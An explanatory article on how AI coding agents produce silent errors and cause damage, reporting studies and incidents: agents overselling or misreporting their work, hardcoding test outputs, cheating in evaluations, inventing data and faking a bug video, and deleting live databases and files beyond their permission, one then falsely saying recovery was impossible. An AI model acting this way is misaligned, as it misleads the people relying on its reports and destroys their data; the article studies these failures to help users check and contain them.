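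Few real datasets have columns as uninformative as these, and newer models may ask for clarification more often. But ordinary requests are ambiguous too. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* mentions a model that reports total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer, and one that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. Both programs could be free of bugs in the usual sense, and reading the code would reveal the mistake only to someone who knew what the user wanted.

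### Wrong units, signs and joins

Six of the 21 silent errors that remained after repairs in Necula's experiment were answers in the wrong unit. If unemployment rises from 5% to 6%, for example, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 20%. A program that reports a rise of "1%" has retrieved the right figures and subtracted them correctly, but it misleads the reader. Necula also warns about comparisons made in the wrong direction. If the question asks for women's unemployment minus men's and the program subtracts women's from men's, the result has the right size but the wrong sign, and a reader who doesn't already know which rate is higher has no reason to doubt it.

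Strict marking can also count correct output as wrong. In the first version of the experiment, the instructions left out the required format for units and rankings. The repair condition then scored 53.3% instead of 76.7%, mostly because the marking rejected correct rankings.

A join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared column, and a bad match can multiply or lose rows. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a request for the average of an index of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. The data came in three files of 8,760 hourly measurements each, with no header row. By default, the standard pandas command for opening such files treats the first row as a header, so the first measurements became the column names. The join then produced a table 260 times too long, without an error message. The user had asked only for the average and would never have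 seen the table. A rule that flagged sudden growth in the number of rows caught the fault.

### Rows dropped without notice

Rows can also go missing because the agent never loads them. In *DAComp* (2025), an agent comparing sales channels left two required data sources out of its plan, so it analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Omitting nearly a quarter of the data biased the sample and invalidated all the analysis that followed.

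The survey script could use a common command that deletes every respondent who left any question blank. Someone who skipped a question about income would disappear from the analysis of exercise. This hardly changes the average if the people who skip questions resemble everyone else, but it can change it a lot if they differ, and the printed result looks normal in both cases.

### Failures hidden by a default or an invented value

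Some programs report success after an operation fails. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that saves data. If saving fails, the function catches the error, writes a warning to a log and returns the status "ok", just as it does after a success. Small apps can also show their users false success messages. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping app whose button displays "Discount applied!" while the total stays the same.

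Parris suspects that training encourages this habit, since people who rate a model's code may penalize a crash more than a poor result. To look for the pattern, Parris ran an automated scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by humans. The scanner reported 1.8 times as many serious findings in the AI group, at 0.435 per file compared with 0.242. This is evidence of a difference in style, but it doesn't test whether training caused it. The scanner also counts suspicious patterns, not actual failures, and programmers sometimes have good reasons to let a program continue after an error.

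A worse outcome is a plausible number that no data supports. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied agents that query online data services, some of which respond to an unrecognised search term with zero rows instead of an error. This happened in 94 of 192 runs. Most of the agents' answers in those runs were suitably cautious, but 28% wrongly told the user, without any hedge, that there was nothing to find, and 12% gave a figure that had not come from the service. Eleven agents tried another search term, but none recovered the data.

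Invented data can end up in a finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested systems that carry out whole research projects. In one run, a system called Agent Laboratory generated a synthetic dataset, evaluated its method on it, and wrote a paper that didn't disclose that the data was synthetic.

### Edge cases

An edge case is an unusual input that the program handles wrongly, like the two photos taken in the same second. Vir and colleagues had three AI systems each build and extend four small web applications, and found 23 distinct failures. In one shopping app, a promotional code worked on ordinary baskets but failed if the basket contained a limited-edition item, so anyone who tested it only on an ordinary basket would have missed the error.

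The image galleries from all three systems saved each favourite by its position in the gallery, not by which picture it was. After the page reloaded, the saved favourites could point to different pictures. A user who checked their favourites right after marking them would have seen the right ones.

Extending an app can also break a case that used to work. All three systems built a conference scheduler in which a speaker could have only one slot. When later asked to allow several speakers per slot, all three removed the one-slot limit, even though the two rules were compatible. A user trying out the new feature has little reason to book the same speaker twice, so they may not notice the error.

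### Random seeds that the program ignores

Many research programs use random numbers, for example to decide which data to train on. They normally generate these numbers from a starting number called a seed. The same seed produces the same choices, so others can repeat the work. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, found a published program for synthesising audio that accepts a seed from the user but never applies it. Two runs with the same seed therefore divide the data differently, with no indication of why the results don't match.

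The result of each run may be valid, but a researcher can still draw the wrong conclusion from it without noticing. Someone who changes the method, reruns the program with supposedly the same seed and sees a better score may credit the change when the cause was a luckier division of the data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which ran experiments on 2,047 datasets, found that picking the seed that gave the best score raised a common measure of accuracy by 0.045, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

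### Test data in the training data

A predictive model should be given its final test on data it has never seen. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model before then, which makes the model look better than it is. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes three common routes. The same records can end up in both the training and test data, the program can scale or select variables using all the data before splitting it, or the researcher can use the same test data repeatedly while adjusting the model.

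*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a data leak in its own first analysis. The project trained seven classifiers on software-package names produced by seven language models, and tested each classifier on the packages from the other models. The code split each model's data at random with a standard command and a fixed seed, but 210 of the 464 packages appeared in the data of more than one model. As a result, 72.9% of the rows in these cross-tests contained names the classifier had already seen, and it could score well by memorising them. No single line of this code was wrong, but the command did not account for the overlap between models. The researchers then repeated the analysis with each package confined to either the training or the test data.

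In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, peeking at test results while making choices raised the accuracy measure by 0.040, and duplicating 10% of the records raised it by 0.013 to 0.026 in models prone to memorising. These increases are modest, but they can make a new method appear to beat an old one, and they may be larger for data with groups or a time order.

Leakage was common long before coding agents. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 affected papers in 30 fields. *ML2B* (2025) used an automated scan to check 2,520 programs written by somewhat older models and found possible leakage in about 4%, though the scan may have missed some. That rate is fairly low, but the programs had to follow a fixed structure that made some leaks less likely.

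### Two errors in simulations of fusion materials

Silent errors can also come from a flawed source or invented measurements, as a case published in May 2026 shows. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory used coding agents to extend the tests of TMAP8. This program simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen and a fuel for fusion, moves through a reactor's materials. Each new test had to reproduce a published experiment from another institution.

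In the first experiment, researchers had irradiated a lithium ceramic and then heated it while measuring the tritium that came out. Irradiation creates defects that trap tritium. Heating repairs the defects, and a repaired defect releases whatever it held. In simplified form, the equation for the amount of trapped tritium, C, is:

Rate of change of C = tritium captured − tritium escaping − k × C

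The last term is the tritium released when defects are repaired, where k is the repair rate. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 read the paper, extracted the equations and wrote the simulation without this term. The paper had left the term out or, as Bhave and colleagues put it elsewhere, was ambiguous about it. The simulation ran, but it overestimated the trapped tritium and did not respond properly to the repair of defects.

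The team found the problem through sceptical human review and extensive testing; automated checks alone did not reveal it. The agent had generated the reference files for the tests, so they were not an independent check. A second agent that wrote tests from the same paper might well have left out the same term. Catching the omission required someone who knew what heating does to defects, or a comparison with the experiment.

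The team later adjusted the model's parameters to fit the measurements, which reduced the error from 23.1% to 9.2%. Fitting is a normal step, but adjustable parameters can sometimes compensate for a missing term, so even a close fit doesn't prove the equations are right.

The second experiment measured deuterium, another form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten with a thin layer of oxide. The data existed only as curves in a published figure, so the team asked an agent running on GPT-5.4 to read off the points. The agent captured some complicated trends but ignored some points and made others up. It expressed no doubt about its accuracy, and people eventually read off the points by hand. This error could have done more damage than a mistake in the simulation, because the team was using the points to check the simulation. If the invented points had gone unnoticed, the team would have adjusted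 the simulation to fit them.

The agents were still useful. Bhave and colleagues estimate that a test of this kind took about six hours with the agents instead of four or five days, though this was not a controlled comparison. The people involved were also specialists who could work from a library of more than 38 earlier tests. Few users of a survey script have comparable expertise and resources.

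### Faults in published research code

Samsonau's tool scicode-lint searches scientific Python code for silent errors. It covers 66 patterns, including data leakage, ignored random seeds and unsafe comparisons of decimal numbers. Large models generated a yes-or-no question for each pattern, and a small model running on a single graphics card checks a file against all 66 in one to three minutes.

In Samsonau's evaluations of the tool, precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds.

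| Code examined | Source of the right answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test files written for the patterns | The test files | 97.7% accuracy |
| 50 generated scripts with 148 planted faults | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% precision, 85% recall |
| Public data-science notebooks, for leakage through preprocessing | Human labels | 65% precision, 100% recall |
| 38 published papers, also used to improve the questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% precision |
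| 35 other papers, held out until the end | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% precision |

Real code was much harder for the tool than its own test files, and nearly half the warnings on the held-out papers were not confirmed. Even so, 24 of the 32 papers with suitable files in the first group (75%) and 12 of 17 in the held-out group (71%) had at least one confirmed fault.

These percentages are not the share of papers with wrong results, because some confirmed faults only waste memory or make a program crash on a computer without a graphics card. In the first group, only five of the 21 warnings that the tool rated critical, such as leakage, were confirmed (24%), so at most five of those 32 papers had a confirmed critical fault. A language model confirmed the faults in both groups, and it came from the same family as the models that wrote the questions, so they may share blind spots. The sample also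 predates July 2025 and doesn't separate human code from AI-written code, so it is better evidence about research code in general than about coding agents.

But the tool also misses faults. In the labelled notebooks, it found none of the cases where the same records were in both the training and the test data. It also examines only one file at a time, while many faults involve several. Records from everyday use miss faults too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed the silent failures of one small agent system for eight weeks, and could include only those that somebody eventually noticed.

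## Can an agent's report on its own work be trusted?

A coding agent normally ends a task by writing a short summary of what it did. A person who doesn't read the code can judge the work only by this summary and the program's output. A silent error leaves the output looking normal, so whether the person checks further often depends on the summary.

Suppose the researcher's survey ran for three years, with each year's answers in a separate file. The agent can't open the third file, so it analyses the other two and reports that it has analysed the survey. The researcher then believes that the table covers all three years, when it is right only for the first two. The agent might also skip a difficult part of the request, such as weighting the answers by age, and call the analysis complete. It might say it has verified the results when it has only run the script once. Or it might write a program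 that passes every test the researcher supplied but fails on almost any other input.

Researchers can compare an agent's report with the log of its commands and their output. The comparison shows whether a statement was false or unsupported. It doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead anyone, which is much harder to determine.

### How often agents oversell their work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, made this comparison for about 8,600 real sessions. More than half came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

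The study counts a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or better verified than the log supports. The agent must also have been able to give an accurate report easily, such as "I did not run the tests". A hedge excuses a false claim only if it names the specific gap, so a vague invitation to report problems is not enough.

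Claude Opus 5 judged each session by written rules. It collected the agent's claims, looked for evidence behind each one, and excluded honest hedges and clearly labelled estimates. Transluce had refined the rules by testing them on 100 random sessions and reading the cases the judge called severe. A case is severe if it has serious consequences, such as an unchecked change going live, or if the conduct is flagrant. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict before deciding whether to uphold it.

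In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user and record their decisions, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer each time and saved a file of decisions that the user had never made. In a much milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. By contrast, an agent that reported 256 passing tests and 8 omitted ones had copied both numbers correctly from the output, so its report counts as accurate under the rules.

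| Source of the sessions | Sessions judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own use | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The percentages are shares of sessions, not of individual summaries. A session counts if it contains even one misleading claim, including one that concerns a side issue or that the agent later corrects. If a session contained ten reports and each had an independent 4% chance of being misleading, the session would have about a 34% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰) of containing at least one misleading report. So the SWE-chat figure doesn't mean that a third of final summaries are false. The judge may have missed some cases, because Transluce found it hard to detect reports that mislead by leaving something out.

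### Why the two rates differ

Transluce doesn't explain why overselling was six times as common in SWE-chat as in its own sessions, but differences between the two sets probably contributed, and session length may be one of them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts, or about 13 per session. If Transluce's sessions were shorter, the agents had fewer chances to make a false claim.

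The users and their tasks differ too. The SWE-chat sessions come from early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and in 41% of the sessions agents wrote almost all the code the developer kept. People at an organisation that studies AI misbehaviour may give more careful instructions or choose tasks that are easier to verify. The models may also differ, since 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer current.

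The lower rate is probably the better guide for one short script from a current agent. The higher rate seems more relevant to a tool that its owner builds over many requests. Neither set of sessions represents people who never read code.

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 search 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent, such as a claim that an upload had succeeded when it had not. This is a share of the problems developers raised, so it can't be compared directly with Transluce's rates.

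The method also counts only what the developer noticed and mentioned, so the figure leaves out false reports that nobody questioned. A person who never looks at the code will probably notice less. Agents seldom corrected themselves. The logs showed a resolution in only 9.33% of all episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent made the correction after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it did so without prompting.

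### Passing the tests without solving the task

A true report can also mislead. An agent may correctly report that all tests pass when the tests cover too little. Agents' own tests often have this weakness, and *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that tests supplied with the task can have it too.

Their 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a description of the program and a set of visible tests, which mostly try one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine the same features in the ways the description requires. The main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

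Gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One agent built a database program that passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but it couldn't group by a column from a joined table. A photo tool could fail in a similar way. Its renaming and duplicate search might each work alone, but if the tool renames the files first, the duplicate search may look for names that no longer exist.

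Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so those results barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. The gap also grew with task size. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

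Length is only a rough guide, since it explained about a fifth of the variation. The smallest task is also longer than most personal scripts, so the trend can't predict the gap for a fifty-line script. The trend gives more reason for caution with a tool that has grown for months and still passes its old tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Deliberate exploits were rare in their data, even though the term suggests trickery. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or from unusual inputs.

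One of the exceptions was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a program that stored the right outputs for the visible tests instead of translating anything. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The automatic search kept the second program because of its higher visible score, and a person who had only the test report would have made the same choice.

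More tests don't always solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. They suggest that better tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the right feedback, and may not help when the task is too hard for it.

Agents also cheat outright more often on difficult tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating attempts, which they detected more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same agent software. In METR's Frontier Risk Report, reviewers judged at least 16% of passing runs illegitimate on tasks of more than eight hours in the same test suite. Cheating was less common on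 easier tasks, and a survey script is a much smaller job.

### What researchers infer about motive

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and said it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when the omission was hard to see. Its final message often contained a long list of completed items, sometimes with check marks, and mentioned the missing work vaguely or not at all. For example, when asked for a small research project that reproduced a published paper and tried some variations, the agent often skipped substantial parts without saying so.

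These observations come from one experienced user and don't measure how often the problem occurs. Greenblatt also notes that the tasks were unusually difficult and that the agents often ran for a long time without supervision. People who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming should see much less of this.

Greenblatt suspects training is the cause. If the people or models that grade an AI's work can't easily check it, they may reward an answer that looks complete over one that admits a gap. The model would then learn habits that make its work look successful, without any plan to deceive. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and did not think they were pursuing coherent goals of their own or sabotaging the work. The observations fit this explanation but are not a test of it, and a model that had lost track of its instructions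 could write much the same summary.

Tang and colleagues had a large collection of logs but could not determine a cause for about half of the inaccurate reports in it. An agent may have misread an output, forgotten an instruction or made something up, and it is often impossible to tell which from the conversation alone.

The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes broke the rules. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some called the forbidden action acceptable, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules, and AISI does not assume that they intended to deceive.

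Greenblatt, however, asked agents a narrower question, "did you complete the full instructions?", and they typically admitted at once that they had not. The two findings are compatible because asking about missing work is different from asking about broken rules, and the researchers used different models and tasks. An admission gives the user something specific to fix, but a denial is much less informative.

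If the summary wrongly says that every photo has a backup, the risk to the photos is the same whether the model was careless or dishonest, so motive makes little difference to the photo tool owner's immediate decision. Motive matters more for predicting what will help prevent false reports. Clearer instructions may prevent a misunderstanding, but they might do less about a habit that training has rewarded.

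### Whether newer models report more honestly

Some evidence points to improvement. Greenblatt found Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing large tasks. He gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but was less confident about overselling in particular. In Transluce's SWE-chat sessions, the overselling rate was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39.6% for Sonnet 4.6, 34.5% for Opus 4.6 and 17.4% for Opus 4.7. But the last figure comes from only eight of 46 sessions, and Transluce warns that such comparisons are unreliable because people used the models for different work. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests.

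OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond what the user had authorised when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds in normal use, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement in conduct, but the test did not measure how accurately the models described their work.

Other tests are less encouraging. AISI found no clear trend in rule-breaking as models became more capable, and concluded that training probably matters as well as ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newer models tested, sometimes described a forbidden action as acceptable when researchers asked about it.

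Greenblatt's impression in April was that models were improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself, especially where results are hard to check. Greenblatt predicted that similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can verify the answer. Some decisions in a research analysis are like this, such as how to treat people who skipped a question.

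The logs that Tang and colleagues studied show a similar mixture. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers' corrections and objections became less frequent, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate reports. Because there were fewer corrections and objections overall, the growing share doesn't necessarily mean more false reports. The increase in share was also not statistically clear when the researchers analysed code editors and command-line agents separately.

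These results suggest that newer models do better work and, in some tests, stay within their limits more reliably, but it is less clear that their reports have become more accurate. A user who gets good results from a new model may therefore start to trust its summaries sooner than the evidence justifies.

### A convincing video of a bug

More detailed evidence from the agent can also be false. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes an example from mid-2025. Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then running on an early version of GPT-5, to find which change, made between two dates, had caused a bug in a program's user interface. The agent's first answer was a change from outside that period, and one or two others were also clearly wrong. It then named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it.

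Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal development environment. The agent falsely said it did not have permission to use that environment and offered a recording from a separate automated browser instead. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something still seemed wrong, so Luu tried both versions by hand and discovered that the agent had recorded an artificial setup it had built to produce the failure, rather than the program that had the bug.

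Luu now uses agents heavily and trusts thorough testing more than human review. Luu still asks for videos, and finds that doing so reduces the number of false bug reports. It helps further if one agent examines the recording and another examines the code that produced it. In the 2025 case, two warning signs came before the video. The agent had confidently given several impossible answers, and it had replaced the environment Luu asked for with its own.

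### What to ask for instead of a summary

The researcher can ask for the exact command that produced the table, its complete output and the location of the final script. The request takes one sentence and requires no knowledge of programming. If the output lists only two input files, or gives the number of respondents from each year, the researcher can see that the third year is missing, which they could not tell from "I analysed the survey data".

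Output that the agent has retyped or summarised is weaker evidence than the command's actual output, since it may be incomplete or invented. Many agents show command output separately from their own messages, so the user can check it there. Running the command again, outside the conversation and on the original files, is better still. If the table comes out differently, or the command doesn't run, the researcher has found a problem without reading the code. The owner of the photo tool can do the same with a fresh copy of the folder.

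A few direct questions can expose gaps that the output doesn't show:

- Which parts of the request did you not complete?
- Which files or services could you not open?
- Which statements in your summary did you check, and with which command?

The last question separates what the agent observed from what it expects. The agent can honestly say "the script should handle blank replies" if it presents this as an expectation, and the researcher then knows to test the script with a blank reply.

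A second agent can help check the report against the work, but it should start from the files and the original request. Greenblatt found that reviewing agents gave a reasonable picture in simple cases, but that a persuasive write-up sometimes convinced them that unfinished work was complete. They also missed more when nobody had told them what kind of problem to look for. For example, a reviewer could receive the three survey files and the script, and report how many rows from each file reach the final table.

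A reproducible result can still be wrong. The script that replaces blank answers with zeros will print an average of 2.0 for the office workers every time it runs. Running the command again confirms that the table came from the script and the files, but the researcher must still check whether the script calculates the right thing.

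## What damage can a small tool do beyond a wrong answer?

The damage a small tool can do depends more on which files, accounts and networks it can reach than on what it is for. On most personal computers, a program can do almost anything the person who started it can do, so one wrong line in a script meant only to count the words in a document could delete the document. A script that tabulates survey answers could mislead the researcher with a wrong table, but it could also delete the survey files, upload the answers to a public website or email every respondent.

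The same is true of the agent that writes the tool, and the agent is less predictable because it chooses new commands as it works, while a finished photo tool runs the same instructions every time. In the best-known cases of lost data, the agent did the damage during a task, before there was a finished program.

### Deleted and overwritten files

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that Baude came back from lunch to find his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes gone. The agent blamed its "own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, but the actual cause remains unclear. Baude recovered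 everything because Dropbox had kept earlier versions of the files where the agent couldn't reach them.

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses stock-option prices and told it to modify only a test copy. The copy contained Windows junctions, which make a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project, where it deleted files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* puts the exact number at 48,218. The agent also damaged the project's Git repository, and the developer couldn't recover the earlier versions stored there. The developer apparently had no backup on another machine. This account rests on one Reddit post, which the developer later deleted.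 If it is accurate, the instruction was clear, but the agent still had permission to delete the originals.

PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms, came close to a similar loss in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

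The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the disk. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains that customers who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since given both the same delay. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" for events such as a data-centre failure. PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full.

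PocketOS couldn't have counted on that. Another Railway customer lost a database volume on 13 April through the same kind of request, though it is unclear whether an agent sent it. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

An AI agent can delete data and then wrongly report that it is unrecoverable. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the coding service Replit. Its agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and then told him that restoring an earlier version would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data, Fortune (2025) reports. According to The Stack, Replit's introductory documentation already described the restore feature. Replit later separated development databases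 from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

In these cases, recovery depended on a copy that the agent couldn't reach. The cases don't show how often agents destroy data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases of damage by AI agents with no attacker involved, but that count doesn't show how many tasks ended safely, and Cyera sells protection against the problem.

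### Leaked keys

An API key, like the token in the PocketOS case, lets a program use an account without anyone signing in. Anyone who copies the key can do whatever it allows, which might include reading email, spending money or deleting a database. A key can leak when its owner shares a project without knowing that one of the files contains it.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found several versions of this mistake. One project's instructions called for disguising an OpenAI key by shifting each character one or two places, so that the key could safely go into public code. The agent did this, although anyone who reads the code can reverse the shift. In another project, the agent saved database backups in the project folder and assumed the user would keep them private. The user published the whole folder, including people's names,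 email addresses and scrambled passwords.

The owner of a leaked key can cancel it and create a new one, which stops further use but doesn't undo what has already happened. Leaking other people's data is worse, because nobody can recall the data once a stranger has copied it. The loss is then limited only by how much the tool had collected.

### Security flaws in published vibe-coded applications

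Deng and colleagues also measured how common security flaws are. They searched GitHub for traces that two popular products, Claude Code and Lovable, leave in a project, and found 74,800 candidates. After removing trivial, enormous and poorly documented projects, they kept only those where AI had written the first version and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, about 96% of them web applications.

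They then drew 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were online. Two coding agents examined each, using two sets of security instructions, and together reported 11,150 flaws. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that people had introduced left 2,125. Another agent checked whether an outsider could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the count to 1,287. Two of the researchers then separately reviewed each remaining flaw and kept only those they both judged exploitable.

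The researchers confirmed 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one, and the median among those was six. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws critical and another 47% high in severity. Two outside security experts examined 20 of the projects and found no flaws that the agents had missed.

The study didn't compare the AI-generated applications with similar human-written ones, so it can't show that AI made them less secure. The applications are also much larger than most personal scripts, with a median of 8,254 lines in the full collection. But even the 15 smallest in the sample, with up to 5,000 lines each, still averaged about two flaws.

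Many of these flaws matter much less if the tool runs on one person's laptop. The study examined only public sites, so the last column below is a judgment based on how each type of flaw works.

| Type of flaw | Applications affected | Importance for a tool with one local user |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control: people can see or change things they shouldn't | 64.0% | Low while nobody else can reach the tool |
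| Injection: the program treats input as instructions | 54.0% | Depends on whether the input comes from other people |
| Authentication failures: logins are missing or easy to bypass | 51.5% | Low while nobody else can reach the tool |
| Cryptographic failures: for example, poorly protected keys | 36.5% | High if the tool holds keys to real accounts |
| Security misconfiguration: unsafe settings | 36.5% | Moderate, because a setting can open the tool to the network |
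| Supply chain failures: for example, outdated packages or published secrets | 28.0% | High, because packages run on the user's own computer |

Even the photo tool can be vulnerable to injection. If it pastes file names into a system command, the computer may run a second command contained in a file's name. The owner's camera will never produce such a name, but a stranger could send a picture that has one. A tool that runs locally and opens as a web page may also accept connections from every device on the same Wi-Fi network, depending on how the agent configured it.

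### Invented and malicious packages

A package is ready-made code that a program downloads from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails harmlessly, but anyone can register most unused names. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the install command installs the attacker's code, which runs with the user's permissions. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

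The newest figures come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Churilov collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models in April 2026 and checked the package names in them against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one nonexistent name.

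An earlier study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best model in 2026 was no better than the best in 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model Churilov tested, had caught up with the commercial ones. The other four models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the rates may not apply to the newest models. Churilov also didn't test agents that can look up a package before naming it, which could prevent most of these errors.

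Attackers don't seem to be registering invented package names in large numbers. Of 2,282 such names, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. One of those packages contained malware, one was empty and another was a placeholder. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. If about 3% of answers include an invented name and 1% of those names get registered, roughly three answers in 10,000 would point to a newly registered package, and many of those packages would be harmless. This estimate is crude because models repeat some names far more often than others. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' products.

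The estimate also leaves out names that somebody had registered earlier. Churilov found that the models still suggest at least 23 names that belonged to malware the registries have since removed. In *Names Can Hurt*, half of the names that small local models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Checking that a package exists therefore doesn't show that it is safe. It is safer to follow a link from the documentation of the project the user wants, or to ask the agent to avoid packages where it can. A Python script that renames files by the date they were last changed, for example, doesn't need any.

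### Bills and messages

Suppose a script uses a paid service that charges one cent per request, and it responds to failure by trying again ten times a second:

$0.01 × 10 × 3,600 = $360 an hour

The script would spend $2,880 if it ran overnight for eight hours. A hard spending limit, or a prepaid balance that doesn't refill automatically, would cap the loss even if the owner slept through an email warning at $50.

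A backup can't undo a sent message. If the researcher's script emails respondents a reminder, a mistake could send it to people who have already answered, send it twenty times, or show all the recipients each other's addresses. The researcher can have the script create drafts instead of sending them, test it on a list that contains only their own address, and set a maximum number of messages per run.

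### Containment, step by step

Containment reduces the damage from a failure without making it less likely, so it lowers the expected loss even if the code doesn't change. The first step is to try the photo tool on a copy of the folder. The September deletion shows that a copy can contain links back to the originals, so it also helps to put the originals out of reach, for example on an unplugged external drive.

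The next step is a backup that neither the tool nor the agent can delete. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. Restoring one folder and opening a few pictures shows whether the backup works. It is better to learn how to restore files in advance, so that the user doesn't have to rely on an agent to judge whether recovery is possible.

Backups also expire. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, according to its *Backups* page. If a tool silently deleted a photo and the owner noticed four months later, no backup on this schedule would still contain it. The loss of a photo can go unnoticed for years, so the owner needs at least one copy that never expires.

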